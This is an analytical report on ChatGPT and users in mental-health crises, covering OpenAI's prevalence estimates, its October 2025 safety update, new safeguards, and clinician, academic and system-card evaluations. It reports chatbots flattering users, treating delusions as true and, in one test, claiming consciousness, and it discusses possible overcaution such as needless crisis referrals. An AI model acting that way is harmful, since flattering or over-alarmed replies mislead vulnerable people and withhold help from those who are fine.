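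Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many of these conversations went badly by applying the rates of undesired replies from OpenAI's tests, and arrived at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These totals are almost certainly too high, because OpenAI's tests use deliberately difficult conversations. The researchers also concluded that chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew. This is more plausible than either total, but it depends on the same rates, and the probability from their model was only 58.6%.

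The same study shows how disclosing a problem can make it look as if it is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model count cases of harm in a public database of AI incidents. The model counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two database entries that were not individual cases, one of them OpenAI's statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thinking.

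The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Counted among | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.07% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | severe potential for reality distortion | Claude conversations in a week | about 0.08% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | severe vulnerability | Claude conversations in a week | about 0.3% |
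| Bergson and colleagues | documented chatbot use that worsened psychosis | patients in mental health care over more than three years | 0.013% |

### Whether ChatGPT caused the conditions

The prevalence of suicidal thoughts among ChatGPT's users doesn't show whether the chatbot causes them, just as the much higher prevalence among people who call suicide hotlines than among people in general doesn't show that hotlines make people suicidal. Some reporting blurred this distinction. Futurism, for example, introduced the estimates with a reference to reports of the chatbot "driving episodes" of psychosis, although OpenAI's figures don't show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

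In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes that professional care is often expensive or slow to arrange, which gives people in distress a reason to turn to a chatbot. The article cites a panel of more than 1,000 young people in which 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 consulted generative AI for mental health advice. Illness, such as mania, can also increase use.

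Studies of individual cases provide slightly more evidence about cause. Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 patients by the role the chatbot seemed to have played. In 18 cases it had amplified existing symptoms, and in three it had apparently triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. In six others the AI was mainly the subject of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes. This could be because people are most vulnerable to a chatbot early in the illness, or because clinicians ask new patients more questions about what they have been doing. The hospital team had no chat logs, and nobody has clinically validated its categories.

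Most of these patients had some psychiatric history, and twenty-five had already taken psychiatric medication. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports from affected people and those close to them. Only 32.4% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned an earlier psychosis. Much of the gap is probably due to the different sources. Hospital records contain a patient's treatment history, but a person filling in a survey may leave it out, and an ex-partner may never have known it. The people who answered the survey were also those who believed that a chatbot had done harm.

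Twenty-four of the 28 hospital cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o was worse than other models, but ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users in that period, and doctors had more reason to ask patients about it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms, such as a chatbot's flattery reinforcing a delusion, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

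OpenAI may have the data for a better test. In April 2025 it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, changing the model's behaviour for many users at a time they had not chosen. If the company ran its system on conversations from the weeks before, during and after the update, a jump in the share of users with signs of delusion would be evidence that the model's behaviour matters. The absence of a jump would not rule out an effect, because a few days may be too short for a delusion to develop. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

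If the estimates are even roughly right, hundreds of thousands of people may be writing to ChatGPT in a state of crisis each week. The quality of its replies to them matters whatever made them ill, and that is reason enough to test how models respond in these situations before releasing them.

### What the critics asked for

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who led the company's product safety team in 2021, responded in The New York Times a day after the figures appeared. Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* that Adler called the disclosure a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had published it "without comparison to rates from the past few months".

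A single estimate cannot show whether the problem is getting better or worse. If 0.15% of users showed heightened attachment in October and 0.30% had done so in May, OpenAI's changes might be working. If the share in May was 0.05%, the problem was growing quickly. Adler asked about the trend because Altman had claimed that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and the company was preparing to allow erotica. Adler doubted the claim and told the company to "prove it," writing that people deserved more than its word.

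OpenAI reported that undesired replies had fallen by 65% to 80% since August, but that figure measures how ChatGPT responds, not how many users show signs of a crisis or emotional reliance. ChatGPT might answer delusional users much better without reducing their number. Platformer hoped that in six months or a year OpenAI would release updated data showing whether changes to the model had reduced the harms themselves.

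Anthropic's researchers published a rough trend, which suggests that measuring one is feasible. In conversations that Claude users had submitted with feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential, their umbrella term for risks such as reality distortion, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not explain the rise. The people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters. OpenAI would have the same difficulty explaining a trend in its own data, but publishing one would still be more useful than publishing none.

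Adler also warned against relying on companies' own analyses. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, recalls in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that he thought companies were more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. She points to the subtitle of OpenAI's post, which leads with the improvement in ChatGPT's replies. Mills Rodrigo goes further and blames the lack of knowledge largely on the companies' "intentional opacity".

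The accusation of selective publication fits the improvement figures better than the prevalence estimates. OpenAI must have known that reporters would multiply 0.15% by 800 million, and a company that cared only about its image would have withheld the number. Publishing it also puts OpenAI at a disadvantage against competitors that publish nothing. This is a reason to require every large developer to publish such figures, but it does not make OpenAI's own estimates any easier to check.

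Outside verification would not require handing over private chats. OpenAI could publish its error rates and sample sizes, or give an independent auditor conversations that clinicians had already labelled to measure how many the system gets right. Phang and colleagues had already published the prompts for their automatic checks without revealing users' conversations.

### No new estimate in 2026

A year later, OpenAI does not appear to have published a second set of prevalence estimates. Its newer numbers measure other things, such as how models respond in simulated conversations, which cannot show how many real users are in danger. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's latest models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

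OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from October 2026, gives figures for real users, but they mainly measure time spent. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours in a row, and nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break either took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Long sessions may accompany emotional reliance, but a student revising for an exam can also spend three hours on ChatGPT. Similarly, the teenagers who kept chatting after a reminder could be the ones most attached to the chatbot or the ones with the most homework.

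Researchers still use the October 2025 percentages because there are no newer ones. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies them to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. That assumes the share stayed the same while OpenAI replaced its models and retired GPT-4o, to which many users were attached. The same passage estimates that 2.4 million of 2.4 billion weekly messages show such signs. But at the October 2025 rate of 0.01%, the result would be 240,000. If 2.4 billion is a daily total, as Gizmodo's weekly count suggests, the result should be about 1.7 million a week.

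## What OpenAI changed in October 2025 and the evidence that it worked

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the August version of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with a new version. OpenAI had used further post-training, informed by clinicians it consulted, to teach this version to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards professional care. It published its definitions and estimates more than three weeks after the release. OpenAI had begun changing other parts of ChatGPT in September, and it kept adding safeguards in 2026.

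### Safeguards around the model

Improving the default model doesn't help people who choose a different one, and paying users could still select GPT-4o. OpenAI addressed this with ChatGPT's existing router, software that picks a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model depending on the conversation. In a 120-day plan published on 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through the safety rules before they answer, and its tests showed that they follow those rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

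By 27 October, OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added the break reminders it had announced in August. Routing works only if the system detects the distress. It also overrides the user's choice of model, so someone who picked GPT-4o for its manner may get a different model when they are most upset.

Parental controls followed on 29 September. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off voice, memory and image generation (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Linked teenage accounts automatically get stricter limits on graphic content and on sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, which only the parent can lift. If OpenAI's systems detect that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people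 reviews the case and alerts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress.

OpenAI acknowledged that these alerts would sometimes be false alarms and that a determined user could get around the content limits. The bigger weakness is that the teenager has to cooperate. Teenagers must accept the link, can break it later (though the parent is notified), and can use ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI was working on predicting users' ages so that it could apply the teenage settings automatically. It was also deciding when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent. A month earlier, it had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

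Adults got a similar feature on 7 May 2026, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system finds a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. The message says that self-harm came up and asks the contact to check in, but doesn't include any of the chat.

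Trusted Contact covers only self-harm, so it would not alert the sister of a man about to lose his savings to manic plans, even though she might be the person best placed to stop him. It also protects only people who set it up beforehand, and someone who has withdrawn from everyone may have nobody to name.

A week later, OpenAI described a way to carry warning signs from one chat to another. A woman might tell ChatGPT on Monday that she has written goodbye letters, then ask a question in a new chat on Thursday that would be harmless from anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning now writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about such earlier remarks. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.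 The notes address a gap the company had admitted in August 2025, but they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

### Three kinds of evidence

OpenAI supported its claim that the October update worked with three sets of results. The table shows them for each hazard.

| Hazard | Undesired replies in production traffic | Undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Passing replies on automated tests, August to October GPT-5 |
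| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| psychosis, mania and delusions | down 65% | down 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% |
| suicide and self-harm | down 65% | down 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% |
| emotional reliance | down about 80% | down 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI estimated how often replies in production traffic, the evidence closest to what users experience, fell short of its taxonomies, and compared the result with the August GPT-5. As with its August claim about GPT-5, it published the percentage decrease but not the rate before or after. With roughly 1.8 million messages a week showing signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% decrease could leave about 126,000 poor replies a week if the rate fell from 20% to 7%, or about 6,300 if it fell from 1% to 0.35%.

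OpenAI attributes the production figure for suicide to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, so routing may account for part of it. The company also does not say whether the two versions handled comparable conversations. If the people who wrote to ChatGPT in October were in less severe distress than those who wrote in August, the rate would have fallen without any improvement in the model.

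For the second set, psychiatrists and psychologists judged replies to difficult conversations. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that the experts reviewed more than 1,800 model responses. The samples therefore probably combine replies from GPT-4o and the October GPT-5, with a few hundred from each model behind each percentage. If GPT-4o's rate of undesired replies was 40% and each model supplied half the sample, the true reduction for psychosis and mania could be anywhere from about 23% to 51% because of chance alone. The differences between the reported reductions of 39%, 42% and 52% therefore mean little.

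The automated tests each used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The mental health and emotional reliance tests appear to be the same ones OpenAI reports in the addendum to GPT-5's system card, which gives scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health and 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance. The blog post truncates these scores to whole percentages and presents them as the rate at which the model complied with "desired behaviors". The addendum's description is safer to use, because it labels them not_unsafe scores, which measure only whether responses meet a minimum standard.

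The suicide figures in the post, 77% and 91%, do not match the addendum in the same way. The August GPT-5 scored 0.874 on self-harm intent and 0.805 on instructions, and no average of the two can be as low as 0.77. OpenAI must have used different conversations or a stricter standard for the post.

### Why the gains differ so much

Failures on the automated mental-health test fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a 90% drop. For the same hazard, they fell 65% in production traffic and 39% in the clinicians' ratings.

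The clinicians compared the October GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI regarded as worse than the August GPT-5, so the choice of comparison model should have favoured their figure. OpenAI had claimed in August that GPT-5 cut non-ideal replies by more than 25% relative to GPT-4o. That figure and the clinicians' 39% may well not be on the same scale, but if they were, the October update itself would have cut undesired replies by less than 19%, since 0.61 divided by 0.75 is about 0.81. The clinicians' result does not confirm the jump from 27% to 92%, because they did not compare the August and October versions of GPT-5.

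The clinicians' figures may understate the improvement, because disagreement between raters makes any improvement look smaller. The raters agreed on 71–77% of replies, as they would if each misjudged about 15% of replies at random. If GPT-4o really gave undesired replies 40% of the time and the October GPT-5 8% of the time, a fall of 80%, raters with that error rate would mark 43% of GPT-4o's replies and about 21% of the new model's as undesired, a fall of only 52%. This calculation assumes that every reply has a correct rating and that the raters miss it by accident, but some of their disagreement was probably about what good care is.

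OpenAI built its automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the old model's score and makes any replacement look better by comparison. Two equally safe models might each fail in 5% of risky conversations, but in different ones. If a company tests both models only on the conversations that the old one failed, the old model will score close to zero and the new one close to 95%. The August GPT-5 still passed about half of the emotional-reliance test, so OpenAI did not select conversations this strictly. It has not said which models' failures it used.

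Researchers at Stanford saw the same effect when they built a test from real transcripts of delusional conversations. When they reran GPT-4o on the transcripts, its replies were much less harmful than the originals, most of which GPT-4o had also written. The researchers expected this because they had selected conversations that went wrong, and a new attempt at the same reply may go better by chance. They add that the live product may also have behaved worse than their rerun, for instance because it remembered earlier chats.

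OpenAI's older self-harm tests offer a partial check because the company had them before it launched GPT-5 in August, so it did not build them around that model's failures. Between August and October, failures fell by 47% on self-harm intent and 44% on self-harm instructions, compared with 90% and 95% on the two new tests. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI had worked on self-harm for years and had less room to improve there, but some is probably because it built the new tests around the August model's failures.

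The update seems to have improved ChatGPT. Results from all three methods improved, and scores also rose in ten of the eleven older categories in the addendum, with only extremism falling slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925. The production figures are probably the best guide to the size of the gain because they come from real conversations rather than a collection of earlier failures, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

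To estimate national totals, Mengesha and colleagues treated results from the difficult tests as representative of ordinary use. They assumed that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of all conversations about suicide or self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They acknowledge that these are simplifying assumptions. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that ChatGPT failed in 60% of all such conversations.

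### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. In October, it reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of difficult long conversations, which were modelled on real situations and chosen because they were likely to go wrong. A chart showed that the October GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor and that its safety declined less as conversations went on.

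The chart covers requests for instructions for self-harm or suicide. These cases are important, but they are also the clearest, because the model mostly just needs to refuse. The chart does not cover conversations in which a user grows steadily more convinced of a delusion or gives up friends for the chatbot. OpenAI also did not say how long the conversations were, how many it used, or whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to replies, someone who made ten such requests in one conversation would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, assuming each reply carried the same independent risk.

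Figures from May 2026 suggest that much remained to be done. OpenAI reported that its work on context had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. With safety summaries, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI again omitted the starting rates, but because a score cannot exceed 100%, the 50% gain means that the model had previously given the intended safe reply in at most two-thirds of OpenAI's hard cases. Seven months earlier, the company had reported a score of more than 95% on long conversations.

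Both results can be true because the tests measured different abilities. In October, the model had to keep refusing an explicit request for instructions. In May, it had to notice that an ambiguous request had become dangerous because of something the user had said much earlier. Adam Raine's parents had described both kinds of failure.

OpenAI also had the safety summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in a later conversation because of something they never said, and the user might not know why its tone had changed.

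### Independent tests before and around the update

The most rigorous outside study of ChatGPT and psychosis tested the model that OpenAI replaced. Elaine Shen and colleagues ran the tests for *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* on 28 and 29 August 2025, and JAMA Psychiatry published the paper on 25 March 2026. The researchers wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make to ChatGPT, covering delusions, suspicion, grandiose ideas, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each with a control statement of similar length and content but without the psychotic element, and gave all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

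Two clinicians rated every reply. When their ratings differed by one step, the researchers' dataset records the more favourable one, which biases the results slightly in ChatGPT's favour. The table shows how much higher the odds of an inappropriate reply were for psychotic statements than for their controls.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |
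| GPT-4o, the previous default for paying users | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
| free version, without an account | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |

If 5% of the replies to control statements were inappropriate, an odds ratio of 9.08 would mean that about 32% of the replies to psychotic statements were, which is roughly six times the rate, not nine. JAMA Network, the journal's publisher, notes that the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. It also notes that most people use the free version, and that people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor.

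Psychiatric News quotes the researchers' conclusion that every version produced poor replies at a rate that would be "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context". That is a fair judgement of ChatGPT in August 2025, but the tests took place five weeks before the October update and so did not cover it. The study also used single messages, so it could not show what happens when a delusion develops over a long exchange.

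Its most useful finding for later work came from an exploratory analysis, in which ChatGPT handled grandiose and disorganised statements worse than delusional ones. Grandiose users are often cheerful, so a model that has learned to be encouraging may respond to their symptoms as if they were good news.

A Princeton team came closer to measuring the effect of the update itself. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second chatbot play the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which began with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudo-scientific ideas. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API, the connection that software developers use, and in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants copied each message across by hand. The team marked every reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or recommending help, and for bad behaviour,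 such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

Earlier tests by one of the team's members provided a comparison for the API. In mid-August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In early October, under the same name, it showed roughly the reverse. Kirgis and colleagues treat this as a warning that silent changes can make an audit out of date within weeks. The reversal is also the best outside evidence for OpenAI's claims, since it shows a large improvement at about the right time. The researchers could not confirm which version they had tested, but the 3 October update is the obvious explanation.

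GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app than through the API, while GPT-4o did much better. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o but only slightly more good behaviour, and it still flattered the user almost once per reply. OpenAI does not say whether its own automated tests resemble the app or the API. If they bypass the app, they may miss the effects of its standing instructions and filters, which could make behaviour better or worse.

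GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals came mostly near the beginning of the conversation, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. OpenAI wanted GPT-5's pattern, since a user who has become more convinced of a delusion needs help more than one who has just mentioned it.

In one conversation, GPT-5's repeated advice seemed to work when the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line. The user then claimed to be in an ambulance and later in hospital, while still typing, and GPT-5 kept responding warmly without questioning it. The test conversations lasted twenty turns, far shorter than those that have led people into trouble. The human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours.

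### Tests by clinicians and journalists after the update

In late November 2025, British clinical psychologists reported that GPT-5 still gave dangerous advice. According to the radio station LBC, Jake Easto, who works in the National Health Service, played a person with psychosis in a manic episode. He found that ChatGPT "failed to identify the key signs", mentioned mental health only briefly, and reinforced the delusional beliefs by engaging with them. The October update was meant to correct these faults. An experienced clinician is a good judge of them, but a few role-plays cannot show how often they occur or whether they were more common in August.

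The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless added the British test to its database of harm caused by AI. The entry, *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), classes the test as an incident because the chatbot's answers had "directly influenced vulnerable individuals". But Easto was a psychologist playing a patient, so the bad advice is evidence of a hazard, not of an injury.

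Journalists also tried the updated model soon after OpenAI announced it. Briefly's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?* reports that its responses were inconsistent. ChatGPT offered crisis resources when a message expressed suicidal thoughts openly, but it sometimes supplied information that it should have withheld from a person at risk. Zainab Iftikhar, who studies chatbots and mental health ethics at Brown University, saw progress in the crisis resources but thought that the mere mention of a lost job should have prompted at least a brief safety check. Asking everyone who has lost a job about suicide would annoy many people, but it is close to what a careful clinician does.

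### Larger tests of later models

By December 2025, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.2 Instant, whose behaviour gives some idea of whether the October gains lasted. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a long conversation in which a user comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The models received none of the conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116, followed by test messages such as a wish to stop psychiatric medication or cut off family. Human coders scored each reply, without knowing which model wrote it, from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour.

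| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, while GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective with more history. Long conversations therefore do not have to weaken a model's safeguards, though OpenAI's admission of August 2025 might suggest they do. The same delusional material can make a model more likely to intervene.

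The long conversation itself is also evidence that the August GPT-5 could go badly wrong in a long exchange, at least with a researcher steering it there. A researcher created the conversation in September 2025, before the October update, by playing the user in the ordinary ChatGPT app with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, the model had adopted the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and begun helping the user to log proof of the simulation.

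Nicholls and colleagues mostly collected one reply per situation and tested the models through the API, so the results may differ from the app. They did not test the October GPT-5, and OpenAI did two more months of work between that model and GPT-5.2. Still, on conversations that OpenAI had not chosen, human coders from outside the company found a very large difference between its old model and a recent one.

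Other research also found that GPT-5 did better than rival or earlier models, but that it was weakest at the earliest stage of a crisis. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), researchers simulated 2,160 crises and judged whether each reply made the situation better or worse. GPT-5's replies helped 86.7% of the time on average, the best of four models. The figure was 76.4% at the earliest stage, when the signs were faint, and 93.0% at the fourth. *Between Help and Harm* found that a small version of GPT-5 handled crises more safely than a small version of GPT-4o, although neither is the model that ChatGPT users normally get.

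There is less agreement that models are steadily improving. The Stanford researchers found no consistent improvement from newer or larger models across all their categories. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the tests themselves, because most are small and simulated and nobody knows how closely they resemble what real users write. Several of the paper's authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental-health chatbot, so there is reason for caution about their comparisons between products. Their criticism of the tests still applies to most of the studies described here.

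### Whether ChatGPT became too cautious

OpenAI's October tests measured only how often replies failed to protect the user. A model that answered every sad remark with a hotline number might pass them all, and the company published no figure for how often ChatGPT now raised concerns with people who were fine. The Decoder pointed out that the warmth that attracts many users can also be risky for people in crisis.

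Newer models may be less cold than the protests over GPT-4o suggested. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on a scale of 0 to 10. In mental-health scenarios, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini scored nearly the same for empathy, at 8.80 and 8.91. GPT-5-mini seems to be better at detecting a crisis, scoring 8.95 to GPT-4o's 8.03, but its advice was rated less safe, at 9.28 to GPT-4o's 9.79. The gap in safety was wider in a scenario about panic attacks, where GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

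Nicholls and colleagues also measured warmth, and the coders rated GPT-4o the least warm of the five models. The safer models often drew on the relationship built up in the conversation, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of tone would not feel like a betrayal. But the study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the users who mourned the model in 2025 had grown attached to later versions, which OpenAI had made more personable. The researchers in both studies did not ask users how the replies felt to them.

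For its 2026 changes, OpenAI did check ordinary conversations, and users in internal tests showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries. But the summaries are supposed to be used only in rare, serious cases, so most everyday chats should be the same either way. A harder test would be among people the system had flagged by mistake.

The model did slightly worse on factual questions after the October update. On a set of 4,000, its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52% and its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. OpenAI does not explain the change, which may have nothing to do with the training on distress.

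A product can also be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, to direct people at high risk to the American suicide hotline. According to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, researchers found that the alert sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but failed to appear in some higher-risk ones. Moving the alert's threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. To reduce both, OpenAI would have to make the system better at distinguishing high-risk users from lower-risk ones.

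## The new tests in each later release

In October 2025, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the baseline tests it runs on new models before release. It built the two test sets the same way as the rest of its Production Benchmarks. One covers its policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment, and the other covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

OpenAI has since published scores for both hazards with successive major ChatGPT models. But when it made the October decision, it noted that the new evaluations "may evolve over time", and within six months it had dropped both from its published table in favour of a different kind of test.

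### The first release under the new tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, sixteen days after announcing the tests. The table shows the not_unsafe scores (the share of replies that break no policy) for the two new models and their predecessors.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August GPT-5 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| October GPT-5 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
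| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |

GPT-5.1 Instant, the new fast chat model, did worse than the October GPT-5 on both tests. Its failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model, calling these regressions slight and pointing out that it still did better than the August GPT-5.

The company also published early results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than the October GPT-5 on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. The emotional reliance result gave some support to the model's bad test score in that area. GPT-5.1 Thinking's test score on emotional reliance fell, but its replies to real users improved in that area, and OpenAI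 was confident in the improvement.

In September 2025, OpenAI had planned for ChatGPT's router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. That model scored higher than the October GPT-5 on self-harm instructions (0.979 to 0.943) and self-harm intent (0.959 to 0.893), but much lower on mental health (0.466 to 0.944). By these measures, after 3 October the reasoning model was a better choice for someone asking about suicide methods but a much worse one for someone who believed that strangers were reading his mind.

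The November table also shows that scores can be compared fairly only within the same table. In October, OpenAI had given the August GPT-5 a score of 0.507 on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later the same model scored 0.688, which means it failed over a third less often. OpenAI must have changed the test conversations or the grading, or the results must vary a great deal from run to run.

### Simulated users

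When a test uses a stored conversation, the user's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies are fixed, so the new model writes only the last reply. For example, a student might tell ChatGPT that she has stopped going to lectures because it understands her better than her classmates do. In the test, the new model takes over after forty messages in which an older model agreed with her. In real use, it could have replied differently at the third message, and the conversation might have gone better, or worse if the new model made mistakes that the old one did not.

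Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced dynamic benchmarks for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these tests, a simulated user responds to the model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. OpenAI describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial, meaning they try to get bad replies from the model. A grader checks every reply the model gives, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policies.

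This is a better test of the weakness OpenAI admitted in August 2025, that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. But the score is the share of acceptable replies, so it doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. A model scores 0.95 on a 20-reply conversation whether its one failure is a slightly clingy remark or encouraging a delusional man to stop his medication.

The Production Benchmarks table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, still included self-harm but no longer included mental health or emotional reliance, the two hazards added the previous October. Published results for those two hazards now came from the dynamic tests, which used simulated conversations.

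The tests became too easy for some models almost at once. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored a perfect 1.000 on mental health, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.999. OpenAI had replaced its Standard tests in 2025 because such high scores could no longer distinguish models.

OpenAI's published self-harm scores for the same models were lower in August than in May. GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 0.924 to 0.816, and GPT-5.5 Instant fell from 0.913 to 0.839. OpenAI reruns older models on its current tests, using their latest versions, and warns that policies, graders and datasets change. The August test was probably harder, which is a sensible way to keep it useful, but it means the two sets of scores can't be compared directly to measure progress.

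### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, has the longest run of comparable scores for the company's reasoning models. The table gives the results of the dynamic tests.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
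| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

Scores rose steadily up to GPT-5.4 and then fell on all three tests with GPT-5.5. On mental health, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.5% to 18%. In March, OpenAI had pointed out that GPT-5.4 outperformed earlier models on every dynamic test. When it released GPT-5.5 in April, it explained how the tests worked but did not comment on the results. The scores in April's table may have been better than the July scores, which came from a rerun, but a gap this large would be hard to explain by the rerun alone.

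The mental-health score recovered with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models OpenAI released in July, but the model's self-harm score was the lowest in the table. The smaller and cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.947 and 0.905 on self-harm. OpenAI again did not comment on the dynamic scores.

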